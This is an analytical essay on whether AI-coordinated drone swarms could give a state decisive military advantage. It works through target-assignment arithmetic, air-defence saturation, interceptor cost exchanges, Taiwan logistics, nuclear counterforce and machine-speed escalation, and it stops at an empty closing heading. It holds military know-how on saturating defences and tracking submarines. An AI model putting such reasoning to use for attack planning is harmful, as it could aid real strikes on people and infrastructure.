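The value of dividing targets among drones is easy to calculate in an abstract case. Suppose several groups of drones each attack 100 equally important, undefended targets with no time limit. Some groups choose targets at random, some receive assignments before launch, and some attack one drone at a time, choosing each target after seeing which are already destroyed.

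| Drones | Chance that an attack succeeds | Targets hit, random choice | Targets hit, assigned in advance | Targets hit, reassigned after each attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100% | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 50% | 63 | 75 | 97 |
| 300 | 100% | 95 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, each random attack has a 99 per cent chance of missing any given target, so a target has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of escaping all 100 attacks, and about 63 targets are hit. In the third row, advance assignment sends two drones to each target, and both fail a quarter of the time. Reassignment does better because no drone attacks a target that an earlier one has destroyed.

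When there are many targets, perfectly coordinated drones can hit at most about 58 per cent more of them than drones that choose targets at random. The gain is that large only when the expected number of successful attacks equals the number of targets. It is small with far fewer drones, because they rarely choose the same target even at random, and with far more, because they hit nearly every target even without coordination.

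The gain looks larger when measured in drones saved. If each drone succeeds half the time, hitting 97 targets would take about 700 drones that choose targets at random, compared with 200 that can reassign themselves. Coordination is therefore most valuable to an attacker who has to destroy nearly everything, such as all the radars protecting a city. Still, a country that cannot build a swarm can often get a similar result by buying more drones. The 500 extra drones would cost $2.5 million at the American price and about $250,000 at the Ukrainian one.

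Random choice may also be the wrong comparison. Pilots could do worse than random if they all go for the most visible tank, or much better by talking to one another. In the all-uncrewed Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv, pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand, according to Petraeus and Flanagan. Compared with well-organised pilots who have working radios, a swarm could gain little from dividing targets.

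A claim that coordination will decide wars therefore has to rest on something else, such as speed, surprise, shared sensing or needing fewer operators.

### Decision speed

Speed helps most when targets move. Suppose a vehicle stays in one place for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment.

| Delay between finding and striking | Chance that the vehicle is still there |
| --- | --- |
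| 1 hour | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 72% |
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 1 second | Almost 100% |

Cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes makes a hit about five times as likely, while cutting it from a minute to a second adds only about three percentage points. A drone flying at 20 metres per second also takes more than eight minutes to cover 10 kilometres, however fast it decides. In most attacks on ground targets, removing slow steps at headquarters would therefore help far more than making decisions in thousandths of a second.

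AI could remove those slow steps without any swarm. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI tools that shorten decisions from days to minutes by combining intelligence, assessing threats and recommending actions. CSIS compared different designs for an AI-assisted staff, and the most adaptive one scored highest in every scenario. Small staffs that learned from feedback produced more workable options than larger traditional staffs, and produced them faster. The report concludes from this that speed can make up for a lack of size (key findings reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2025). This is fairly weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a staff that produces more options does not necessarily win more battles.

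Very fast decisions matter more when machines fight machines. A defence that faces dozens of incoming drones may have only seconds to choose which to shoot first, and a person would probably be too slow. Petraeus and Flanagan claim that the side that waits for human approval will lose. This is most convincing for that kind of defence, and less convincing for an attack on a bridge, because the target will not move while a person decides.

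Over a whole war, how fast a side adapts may matter more than how fast it acts in battle. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, argues that the side that learns and adapts fastest will win. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. Ukraine usually updates its drone software every two weeks, so it could do so 32 to 43 times in that period. This advantage comes from the engineers and soldiers behind the drones, so an army could have it without swarms.

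### Surprise

Surprise is the most valuable of the four in Hughes's model, because the first effective salvo can end the battle. A swarm could help achieve surprise by launching drones from many scattered places, keeping radio contact to a minimum and bringing them together only in the last minutes. Davis expects cheap sensors to make it extremely hard to gather a force unseen, so an attacker that didn't have to gather its forces until the end would have a considerable advantage.

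But people can also plan a surprise attack, as Ukraine did when it struck Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. Surprise is hard to repeat, since the victim will move aircraft, build shelters and watch for the same method. To give a decisive advantage, the first attack would have to do so much damage that the enemy could not recover and keep fighting.

### Shared sensing

The benefit of shared sensing has no fixed limit, unlike that of dividing targets, which is at most 58 per cent. Suppose 100 drones search a large area and two of them find a column of vehicles. If those two can't tell the others, only they can attack. If they can, all 100 drones can attack, which would multiply the force by 50.

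Armies already share sightings by radio and video, so the gain from coordinating drones has to be measured against a human network that is slower and easier to jam. That gain could still be large where jamming has cut the link to headquarters but not the short links between neighbouring drones.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the two drones had found plywood decoys, all 100 might be wasted attacking them. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers expect AI to become very good at this kind of deception. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. They do not expect the side with the better sensors to see everything, because an AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

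The mathematical argument is that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This is true, but a quick approximate answer is often good enough to aim a weapon. The argument is strongest when the enemy can deliberately create cases that are hard to solve.

### Fewer operators

A shortage of pilots can make a large stock of drones useless. In the example with ten ships, an army with 50 pilots who each fly one drone could own 10,000 drones and never get one through, because it could send only 50 at a time. Raising the operator ratio from one drone per pilot to two would decide the battle, because the army could then send 100 at once and disable the fleet.

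The strongest reason to think coordination could matter a great deal is probably that it lets a country use more of its fleet at once. However, autonomy in single drones can achieve much of the same effect. Drones that fly to fixed coordinates need no pilot in flight, so one team can launch hundreds at buildings, runways and parked aircraft. Coordination adds most against targets that move or hide, because a person or system has to keep deciding which drone attacks which target.

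### One commander or many

Amodei's army has a single AI at the top, but the RAND researchers think AI will not favour central control. They expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. According to ScienceBlog's account of the report, AI may remove the limits of human thinking, but headquarters and units at the front will still each know things the other does not.

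Amodei's drones also have capable AI on board, so his description is closer to this than it first appears. The disagreement is about how much the AI at the top could know. It could direct a war from one place if communications were nearly perfect, but under heavy jamming it would have to rely on local machines, which might work against each other. CSIS similarly warns that independent AI agents can fragment an army's efforts unless they share a command logic.

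### What would have to be true

Coordination could give one state a decisive advantage only if it worked among thousands of machines while an enemy was trying to disrupt it, and no group of even 100 machines is known to have coordinated under those conditions.

Coordination would also have to be worth more than a rival could gain by buying more drones. In the abstract case with 200 drones, reassigning them after every attack was worth as much as having about three and a half times as many drones. A rival with China's factories might be able to build that many, so the advantage would have to come from several sources at once, such as a good first strike, a shared picture of the battlefield that survives jamming, and many drones per operator.

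The leading state would then need enough drones within reach of the enemy, with replacements on the way. Quadcopters that can fly only 15 kilometres are of little use in the western Pacific, however well they coordinate.

A country's commanders and troops would have to know how to use its swarms. Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026 that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American armed forces in adopting AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. The United States could therefore be late to field the best swarms, despite having the best AI companies.

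For coordination to decide a war, victories in battle would have to produce the political result that the state wants. Scharre writes that in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days and controlled the air. Iran still fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When he wrote, Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its aims. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic bombing failed again, even with the help of AI. The war did not test swarms, but it shows that a huge military lead can fail to produce a settlement.

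Finally, the lead would have to last long enough to matter, despite new defences, imitation and nuclear weapons. CNAS (2024) found that drones in Ukraine had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other. RAND advises the Pentagon against planning on an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

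If each of these six conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being met, and they were independent, the chance of meeting all six would be about 26 per cent. They are probably not independent. AI as powerful as Amodei describes might improve the software, the factories and the war plans together, which would make meeting all six much more likely. With AI only somewhat better than today's, a country would have to meet each condition separately, and its rivals would have years to respond.

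## What could prevent or shorten a decisive advantage

A state with the world's best coordinated drones would still have to get past its rivals' defences, stay ahead of imitators, fight at long range and avoid nuclear retaliation. The threat of nuclear retaliation is probably the strongest of these limits, because a country that can destroy an attacker's cities does not need to match its drones. The other three could make an advantage smaller or shorter, but the evidence on them is more mixed.

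### Saturation

Saturation happens when more attackers arrive than a defence can engage in the time available. Suppose a city's defenders detect drones 15 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. The defenders have 300 seconds before the drones arrive. If each gun needs 30 seconds per drone, ten guns can engage 100 drones in that time. If 130 arrive together, 30 get through even if every shot hits.

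Faster drones have the same effect as more drones. If the drones flew three times as fast, the defenders would have 100 seconds, and the same ten guns could engage only 30 drones.

Russia now uses speed in this way. UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* gives Ukrainian military figures for 22–28 November 2026, when Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, including decoys. Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of the slower drones but only 77 per cent of the jet-powered Shaheds, which made up nearly 60 per cent of the total. By those figures, about 255 of the roughly 325 drones that got through were jet-powered.

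Ukraine may be getting better at intercepting jet-powered drones. A month earlier, it was stopping nearly 60 per cent of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026). But the November figure covers all jet-powered Shaheds, so some of the apparent improvement may come from counting different models.

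### The cost exchange

A defence that hits every drone can still fail if it runs out of money or ammunition. The cost exchange compares the defender's spending with the attacker's. A Shahed costs about $50,000 to make and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, according to Korte (2026). Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*.

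A hundred Shaheds cost the attacker $5 million. The table shows the cost of stopping them if every missile hits and 60 per cent of interceptor drones succeed.

| Interceptor | Price | Number needed | Total cost | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | $4 million | 100 | $400 million | $80 |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1 million | 100 | $100 million | $20 |
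| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 167 | $500,000 | $0.10 |

The choice of interceptor therefore determines which side has the cost advantage. The table leaves out radars, aircraft and crews. Including them would make interceptor drones look more expensive. It also leaves out the value of the target. Spending $4 million to save a power station is sensible, but a defender cannot do it thousands of times.

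### Interceptors in the 2026 Iran war

US forces used Patriots in the war mainly against ballistic missiles, for which CSIS's *Last Rounds?* says there is no good alternative. The report found that US forces only rarely fired Patriots at drones and mostly used helicopters, fighter aircraft and air-to-air missiles instead, although the Gulf states may have fired Patriots at drones in the first days. These findings conflict with the popular account, which Andreas Urbanski's RUSI commentary suggests, that cheap drones emptied America's stock of Patriots.

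The United States is short of interceptors. Korte reports CSIS's July estimate that it had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its pre-war stock, and 234 to 278 interceptors for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, down from 452. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's inspector general on "strategic inventory shortfalls", although President Trump and Pentagon officials say that munitions are sufficient.

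CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that rebuilding Patriot and THAAD stocks would take three years or more, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates at least five years for some interceptors. Mark Cancian of CSIS, quoted in Army Times (2026), says that a missile can take three to five years to arrive after Congress funds it.

Allies are already feeling the effects. An American official and a NATO official called the shortage of US interceptors in Europe "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). Zelensky said Ukraine stopped only one of 27 Russian ballistic missiles on 1 August because it had no Patriots left to fire, according to NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). From September to November it stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles,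 or 8 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine was stopping more than 80 per cent of drones.

The Gulf states also did well against drones. By 8 March the United Arab Emirates had detected 1,422 and stopped 1,342, or 94 per cent, according to Breaking Defense. It published less data after that, so its later success rate is unknown. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that some Gulf states reported overall rates of 80 to 90 per cent, which the United States had not independently verified. The crowded sky also caused mistakes, including Kuwait's shooting down of three American F-15E fighters.

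Much of the defence against Iranian drones and missiles consisted of US and Israeli bombing of launchers, stockpiles and factories in Iran. After a week, Iranian drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and missile launches by 90 per cent. Only a side that controls the air can use this method, so it would help the leading power more than the countries it attacks.

### Interceptor drones, microwaves and lasers

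A poorer country can afford interceptor drones. Ukraine made 100,000 in a year, and more than 60 per cent of their missions succeeded, according to its National Security and Defense Council. *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the country's procurement agency supplied twice as many in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025. By the end of winter, interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed, a Ukrainian air force commander said in a statement from the force's press service, cited in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026).

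The headline of Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* overstates the progress. The article quotes the defence minister as saying that interceptor drones' share of the Shaheds shot down had doubled. The overall interception rate was already too high to double.

The supply of interceptor drones no longer seems to be the main limit. Stopping 273 drones a day, the average in late November, would take about 455 interceptors at a 60 per cent success rate, and Ukraine was receiving almost 950 a day in December 2025. Crews, radar coverage and the speed of the new jets are probably bigger constraints. Interceptors that divide the targets among themselves would waste fewer attempts, so a breakthrough in swarming could strengthen defence as well as attack.

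Microwave and laser weapons could make each shot almost free. A microwave weapon disrupts a drone's electronics with a burst of radio energy, and in tests such weapons have stopped dozens of small drones at once. But their range is short, and shielding can protect a drone. A laser reaches farther but has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, and cloud or dust weakens it. If a laser has a range of five kilometres and needs five seconds per drone, it can stop 20 propeller-driven Shaheds before they arrive, so a large enough attack can saturate lasers too. There is still little public evidence of how either weapon performs against a mass attack in war.

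People who expect a decisive advantage reply that these are only current defences against current drones. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that militaries without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. A state with much better AI could design drones that evade existing defences and build better defences of its own. This is possible, but Ukraine made interceptor drones quickly and cheaply without leading the world in AI, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage would be decisive.

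### How quickly rivals copy drones

Designs for cheap drones spread within a few years. Iran began supplying Shaheds to Russia in 2022, and Russia now makes its own version, the Geran-2. The United States also copied the Shahed. Its version, LUCAS, costs $35,000, and US forces used it against Iran in 2026. CSIS reports that wreckage in the United Arab Emirates may have come from a Geran-2 with Russian jam-resistant navigation. If so, Russia had improved Iran's drone and supplied the new version to Iran within four years.

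The United States copied the design, but CSIS found that it had too few LUCAS drones to match Iran's salvos. It also had too few cheap interceptors, although the Pentagon had been working on counter-drone weapons for about a decade and had watched the war in Ukraine for four years. It has since begun to spend more. In September 2026 a Pentagon task force awarded ten counter-drone contracts worth up to $4.15 billion to protect defence sites, according to Executive Gov.

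In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes such delays to an innovation's cost and to how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Rich powers can buy an expensive weapon that fits their existing habits. They find it harder to adopt an innovation that requires new careers, training and command arrangements, and newer organisations may overtake them. Few navies mastered aircraft carriers because they required both money and reorganisation. Suicide bombing cost very little, but several older armed groups with established methods never adopted it.

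Horowitz expects organisations to adapt more easily if they spend money on experiments, define their main task broadly and are fairly young. Ukraine's drone units fit this description well, and much better than the US Army does.

By this reasoning, single FPV drones should spread quickly, as they have, because they are cheap and a small unit can learn to use them. Swarms of thousands should spread more slowly because, even if the machines are affordable, commanders would have to give up control over individual strikes and reorganise supply, training and communications around the swarms. A country that managed this first could keep its lead for years. But the same difficulty makes it less likely that the country with the best AI will also be the first to field good swarms.

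### Software, combat data and open models

A drone's software is easier to copy than its hardware but harder to recover from a crash. An army that finds a crashed drone can measure its wings and identify its parts. It may also recover the recognition model from the chip, unless the maker encrypted it. But the drone will not contain the training data, failed versions or test results that the army would need to improve the model.

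However, a country may be able to get combat data by trading for it. Urbanski writes that Russia's drone war has produced the largest collection of battlefield drone data in history, and that Russia needs Chinese parts. He raises the possibility that China, which has not fought a war since 1979, could trade parts for this data. The data might be less useful than he suggests, since drones trained to find tanks in Ukrainian fields would need different training to find ships in the Taiwan Strait.

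AI models spread in two other ways. A developer can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Urbanski says Chinese companies use it to copy American capabilities for a fraction of the cost. Developers can also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's permission. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads. Export controls do not cover such models, and their developers cannot switch them off.

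Open-weight models narrow a lead in general AI more than a lead in drone swarms. They can help a small country write drone software, analyse images or plan an attack. But answering questions well does not by itself enable a model to assign targets among 1,000 drones under jamming, and most open-weight models are too large to run on a cheap drone. Urbanski's claim that America's lead in frontier models has "evaporated" is too strong, since the best American models are still ahead.

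The counterargument is that copying may be too slow. If rivals need a year to copy a model and the leader produces a much better one every three months, the rivals will always be about four generations behind. They also can't distil a model that the leader keeps secret. This argument is strong for software, but the leader also has to turn its software into a fleet. If building and training that fleet takes three years, rivals that copy the software in one year have two more years to catch up before the fleet is ready.

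### Distance and Taiwan

Distance would make it hard for the United States to use most cheap drones in a war over Taiwan. CSIS puts the range of first-person-view drones at roughly 20 miles (32 kilometres), while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. LUCAS can fly about 800 kilometres, so it could reach Taipei from Okinawa, about 630 kilometres away, but not from Guam, about 2,700 kilometres away.

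Designing a drone for long range also reduces the explosive power it can carry. LUCAS carries a 40-pound warhead, compared with 1,000 pounds for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile that costs $2.6 million. Matching that weight would take 25 LUCAS drones, at a total cost of $875,000. That is still cheaper, but 25 small explosions may not destroy a bunker or sink a large ship.

Resupply depends on a few ports and runways. A Shahed-sized drone weighs about 200 kilograms, so launching 1,000 a day would require 200 tonnes of drones daily. Three large transport aircraft could carry that much, but they could not land on a cratered runway. American warships depend on ports because they have to return to one to reload their large missiles. The Pentagon would also need far more drones, because the 1,300 one-way attack drones it sent to the Middle East in 2026 would last just over a day at 1,000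 a day.

In January 2023 CSIS published the best-known wargame of a Chinese invasion, which its researchers ran 24 times. In most runs Taiwan survived with American and Japanese help, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Taiwan's defense depended on American forces being able to fight from bases in Japan. China could also cut Taiwan off, leaving it to fight with the weapons it already had. Those may not be enough, and Taiwan fears that 102 Patriots will arrive late, according to The Economist's *What happens when interceptor missiles run out?* (2026).

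Newer evidence is worse for the United States. The Economist cites a Heritage Foundation study in which American forces run out of interceptors within days of the start of a war with China and can't use their bases in Japan and Guam. If that is right, one of the main conditions for success in the CSIS wargame no longer holds. Neither study tested large autonomous swarms, and a wargame's results depend heavily on the rules its designers choose.

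Distance hurts China much less, because it can launch long-range drones from its own coast and replace them by road and rail. But to invade Taiwan, it would also have to move troops across the strait in slow, easily seen ships within reach of Taiwan's drones. Cheap drones could therefore make an invasion harder, even though they would make it easier to bombard the island. US commanders hope to exploit the ships' vulnerability by filling the strait with uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft, a plan they call "Hellscape".

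After a successful landing, China would still have to govern about 23 million people. A common rule of thumb for occupations is 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 460,000 for Taiwan. Drones can watch streets and kill people, but they are much less useful for running a port, restoring the water supply or persuading officials to cooperate.

Future technology could weaken each of these limits. Fox News reports that Russia is experimenting with "carrier" drones, which would extend the range of smaller drones by releasing them in flight. The drone army Dario Amodei imagines could suppress dissent as well as win battles, so an occupation would need fewer troops. A state might also get what it wants without an occupation, through a blockade or the threat of bombardment. Iran's resistance to a far stronger air force suggests that such threats often fail, but Iran did not face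 an enemy that could follow every person in its cities.

### Could anyone destroy a nuclear arsenal first?

A nuclear-armed state that loses every drone battle can still threaten its enemy with more damage than the enemy would accept in order to win. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy discussed their Foreign Affairs essay on AI and deterrence on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to a summary by Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they argue that AI's power to give one country total dominance will remain limited as long as its rivals can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack (a secure second-strike capability).

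AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. An attacker does not know where every submarine and mobile launcher is, and its missiles are not precise and fast enough to destroy every silo before the missiles inside can launch. But the article argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* names three systems that AI might help a country develop: sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, missiles precise enough to limit civilian deaths, and defences that stop whatever the strike misses.

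Large sensor fleets are the most direct link between drones and nuclear weapons. Suppose a country's submarines hide in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Canada. The table shows how many underwater sensors would be needed to cover that area without overlap.

| Distance at which a sensor detects a submarine | Sensors needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 kilometre | 3.2 million |
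| 5 kilometres | 130,000 |
| 10 kilometres | 32,000 |
| 50 kilometres | 1,300 |

An attacker might be able to afford 130,000 simple sensors, which would cost $1.3 billion at $10,000 each, but using them would be harder. Ordinary radio signals travel only a short distance through seawater, so the sensors would have to surface, use cables or send slow sound signals. Their batteries would run down, currents would move them, and the other side could remove them. If each sensor gave one false alarm a year, the attacker would have to check about 356 a day.

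An attacker could avoid searching the whole ocean by following each submarine from its port. Trailing ten submarines would require ten reliable pursuers, plus spares. The Pentagon's research agency once designed an uncrewed ship, the Sea Hunter, to trail diesel submarines. But a submarine's owner could sink the pursuer, send out decoys or escort the submarine.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. In a 2015 article, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argued that the United States had been much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War than outsiders realised. But in 1991, American aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. In 2026, Israel said that 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day, according to CSIS. That is a great improvement, but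 it took the United States and Israel more than two weeks, even with control of much of Iran's airspace, and a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear forces within minutes.

Simultaneous success is hard even with excellent weapons. The next table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers |
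| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In reality, the outcomes for different submarines would be linked. A new sensor that detects submarines through seawater might reveal all of them, and a leaked plan or a software fault might save them all. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole strike against the real enemy. Because a submarine travelling at 20 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, the attacker would need weapons close to every submarine from the start.

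A few surviving nuclear weapons may be enough to deter an attack. Britain normally keeps only one of its nuclear-armed submarines on patrol and relies on it for retaliation. If one submarine with 12 missiles escaped, the attacker could lose several of its largest cities. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that an attacker with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

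Those who expect a decisive advantage think missile defence could remove the remaining risk. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could produce "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". Even 1,000 interceptors for each of 100 missiles would total 100,000. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year by 2030. At that rate, making 100,000 would take 50 years, and Patriots are not designed to stop intercontinental missiles. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on an enormous industrial expansion, which rivals would probably notice in time to build more missiles or hide them better.

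An attacker could also try to disable nuclear weapons with cyberattacks, but Lawfare points out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment and that delivery systems can run on 1950s technology. An attack on the communications that carry a launch order would be more likely to succeed. States can guard against this by giving submarine captains orders in advance, as Britain does with sealed letters from the prime minister.

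The more plausible danger may be gradual. The LessWrong essay describes a leading state that weakens its rival through many small steps, none of which seems worth a nuclear war, or uses persuasion to influence the rival's leaders. Submarines offer little protection against that. China or the United States might also accept defeat over Taiwan rather than use nuclear weapons, so a lead in drones could still decide a regional war. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Those with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally they can trust would have to rely on defences, imitation and distance.

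## How large autonomous fleets could start or widen a war

Large autonomous fleets could make war more likely even if they gave no country a decisive advantage. They could weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, or help a small clash grow into a large one. No two armies have yet faced each other with large forces that choose their own targets, so these arguments rest on simple models, comparisons with older technology and a few wargames.

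### When striking first looks better

A government that fears an attack can strike now or wait. Suppose it expects to lose L1 if it strikes first and L2 if the enemy does. Striking costs it L1 for certain. Waiting costs it L2 only if the attack comes, so the expected loss is p × L2, where p is the chance of an attack as the government sees it. Striking first therefore looks better when:

p > L1 ÷ L2

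If the losses are 40 and 50, striking first makes sense only if the government is more than 80 per cent sure of an attack. If they are 20 and 80, it makes sense once the government is more than 25 per cent sure.

In the simplest case, the ratio is the share of the enemy's weapons that would survive a first strike. If the enemy's full force can do 80 units of damage and a first strike destroys three quarters of that force, the rest can do 20.

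Swarms lower the ratio when the other side's forces are concentrated. Suppose a swarm can destroy 150 sites before the enemy reacts. An enemy with its aircraft and launchers at 200 sites would lose three quarters of them, so the threshold is 25 per cent. If it instead spread an equally powerful force of cheap drones over 750 barns, garages and trucks, it would lose only a fifth, and the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Drones can therefore make a crisis less stable when used to attack, but more stable when they form a dispersed force that is hard to destroy.

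Both sides have to disperse their forces for this to work. A country that buys attack swarms but leaves its bombers parked in rows, as Russia did before Operation Spiderweb, gives its rival a reason to strike first. If the country realises this, it also has more reason to expect an attack, which raises its own p.

Burgess Laird's RAND commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) describes the same pressure in a future crisis between the United States and Russia. A state facing weapons that act at machine speed may strike first because it fears that waiting would force it to strike back from a much weaker position. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer add that small drones could kill political leaders or damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. They concede that an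 attacker might doubt such a strike would work, but they think the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

Leaders act on their beliefs about p and the losses, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that AI's effect on stability will probably depend as much on what a state believes the technology can do as on what it can actually do. A television report that exaggerates a swarm's abilities could therefore make a first strike look more urgent to both the country that broadcasts it and its rival.

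The threshold matters because it can determine whether leaders strike in response to a false alarm. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and their warning sensor detects 90 per cent of real attacks but also gives an alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no attack. An alarm would raise the chance of an attack to 32 per cent, which is above the 25 per cent threshold for a strike but far below the 80 per cent threshold. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality then detected nothing, the chance would fall back to 5 per cent. Leaders have time for that second check if their force can survive a first strike.

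The rule probably overstates the appeal of striking first, because it leaves out losses that a war would cause whoever started it. Suppose lost trade, later fighting and damage to alliances would add 100 units to the government's losses in either case. The losses of 20 and 80 become 120 and 180, and the threshold rises from 25 to 67 per cent. The threat of nuclear retaliation would raise it further. Even with a swarm that would win the first hour, a government therefore has much less reason to attack if it expects the war to last for years.

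### Escalation at machine speed

Machines could also start a war that neither government had decided to fight. Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two swarms operate close together. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, by evading the attack or by firing before it loses its own drones. The software might mistake sunlight for a rocket flame, or react to a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. Neither side could test the encounter in advance, because neither would have the other's software.

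Whether such a clash grows depends on the size of each side's responses. Suppose each side's software responds to every attack with 30 per cent more drones than it faced, and each response takes ten seconds. An attack by one drone would lead to an attack by about 2,600 after five minutes (1.3³⁰). If each response were 10 per cent smaller than the last attack, the exchange would die out, so fast software does not necessarily escalate a clash. But if a swarm's drones report the same attacker twice, software set to match the attack could overestimate it and respond with more drones than it faced.

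*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme hypothetical scenario in which states deploy fleets of tens of millions of drones programmed with "red lines". Crossing one line triggers an attack that crosses a more serious one, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. The fighting eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario shows how automatic rules could trigger one another, but it is not evidence that they would. It also assumes that governments would keep the rules in place through repeated automated conflicts.

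Commercial programs have already set each other off. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one seller eventually stepped in. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was more serious. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American share prices, and automatic circuit breakers then suspended trading. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports fears of a military equivalent, which some writers call a "flash war".

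Altmann and Sauer themselves point out the main limit of their comparison with stock trading, which is that an exchange has an authority that can make everyone stop, while states have none above them. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

In other ways it is easier to interrupt. A program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but drones have to fly to their targets, and one-way drones are destroyed when they strike. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second covers only 200 metres in ten seconds, so the five-minute escalation above could happen only between forces already very close together. Two groups of quadcopters flying towards each other from ten kilometres apart would take about four minutes to meet, perhaps long enough for a commander with a working link to call them back. Missiles and automatic guns would leave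 much less time.

American and Soviet warning systems gave several false indications of nuclear attack, including one from sunlight reflected off clouds and another from training tapes fed into the system by accident. People had time to check these warnings, and used it well, because missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours. Altmann and Sauer fear that armies will give up that time to win battles.

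Competition puts pressure on states to delegate lethal decisions to machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would do this only in areas that move faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare, but conceded that a rival's choices might force it to reconsider. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". CNAS warns that governments could then find it harder to manage escalation and end the war. A ceasefire order might not reach machines designed to keep fighting under jamming, although small quadcopters would run out of battery within about an hour.

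Armies also have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because a fast autonomous force could destroy its own side's units before anyone stopped it. A flash war between large swarms is unlikely for now, because only small groups have coordinated in combat. But automated ship and missile defences already exist, so a smaller clash at machine speed is possible today.

### When every machine has the same fault

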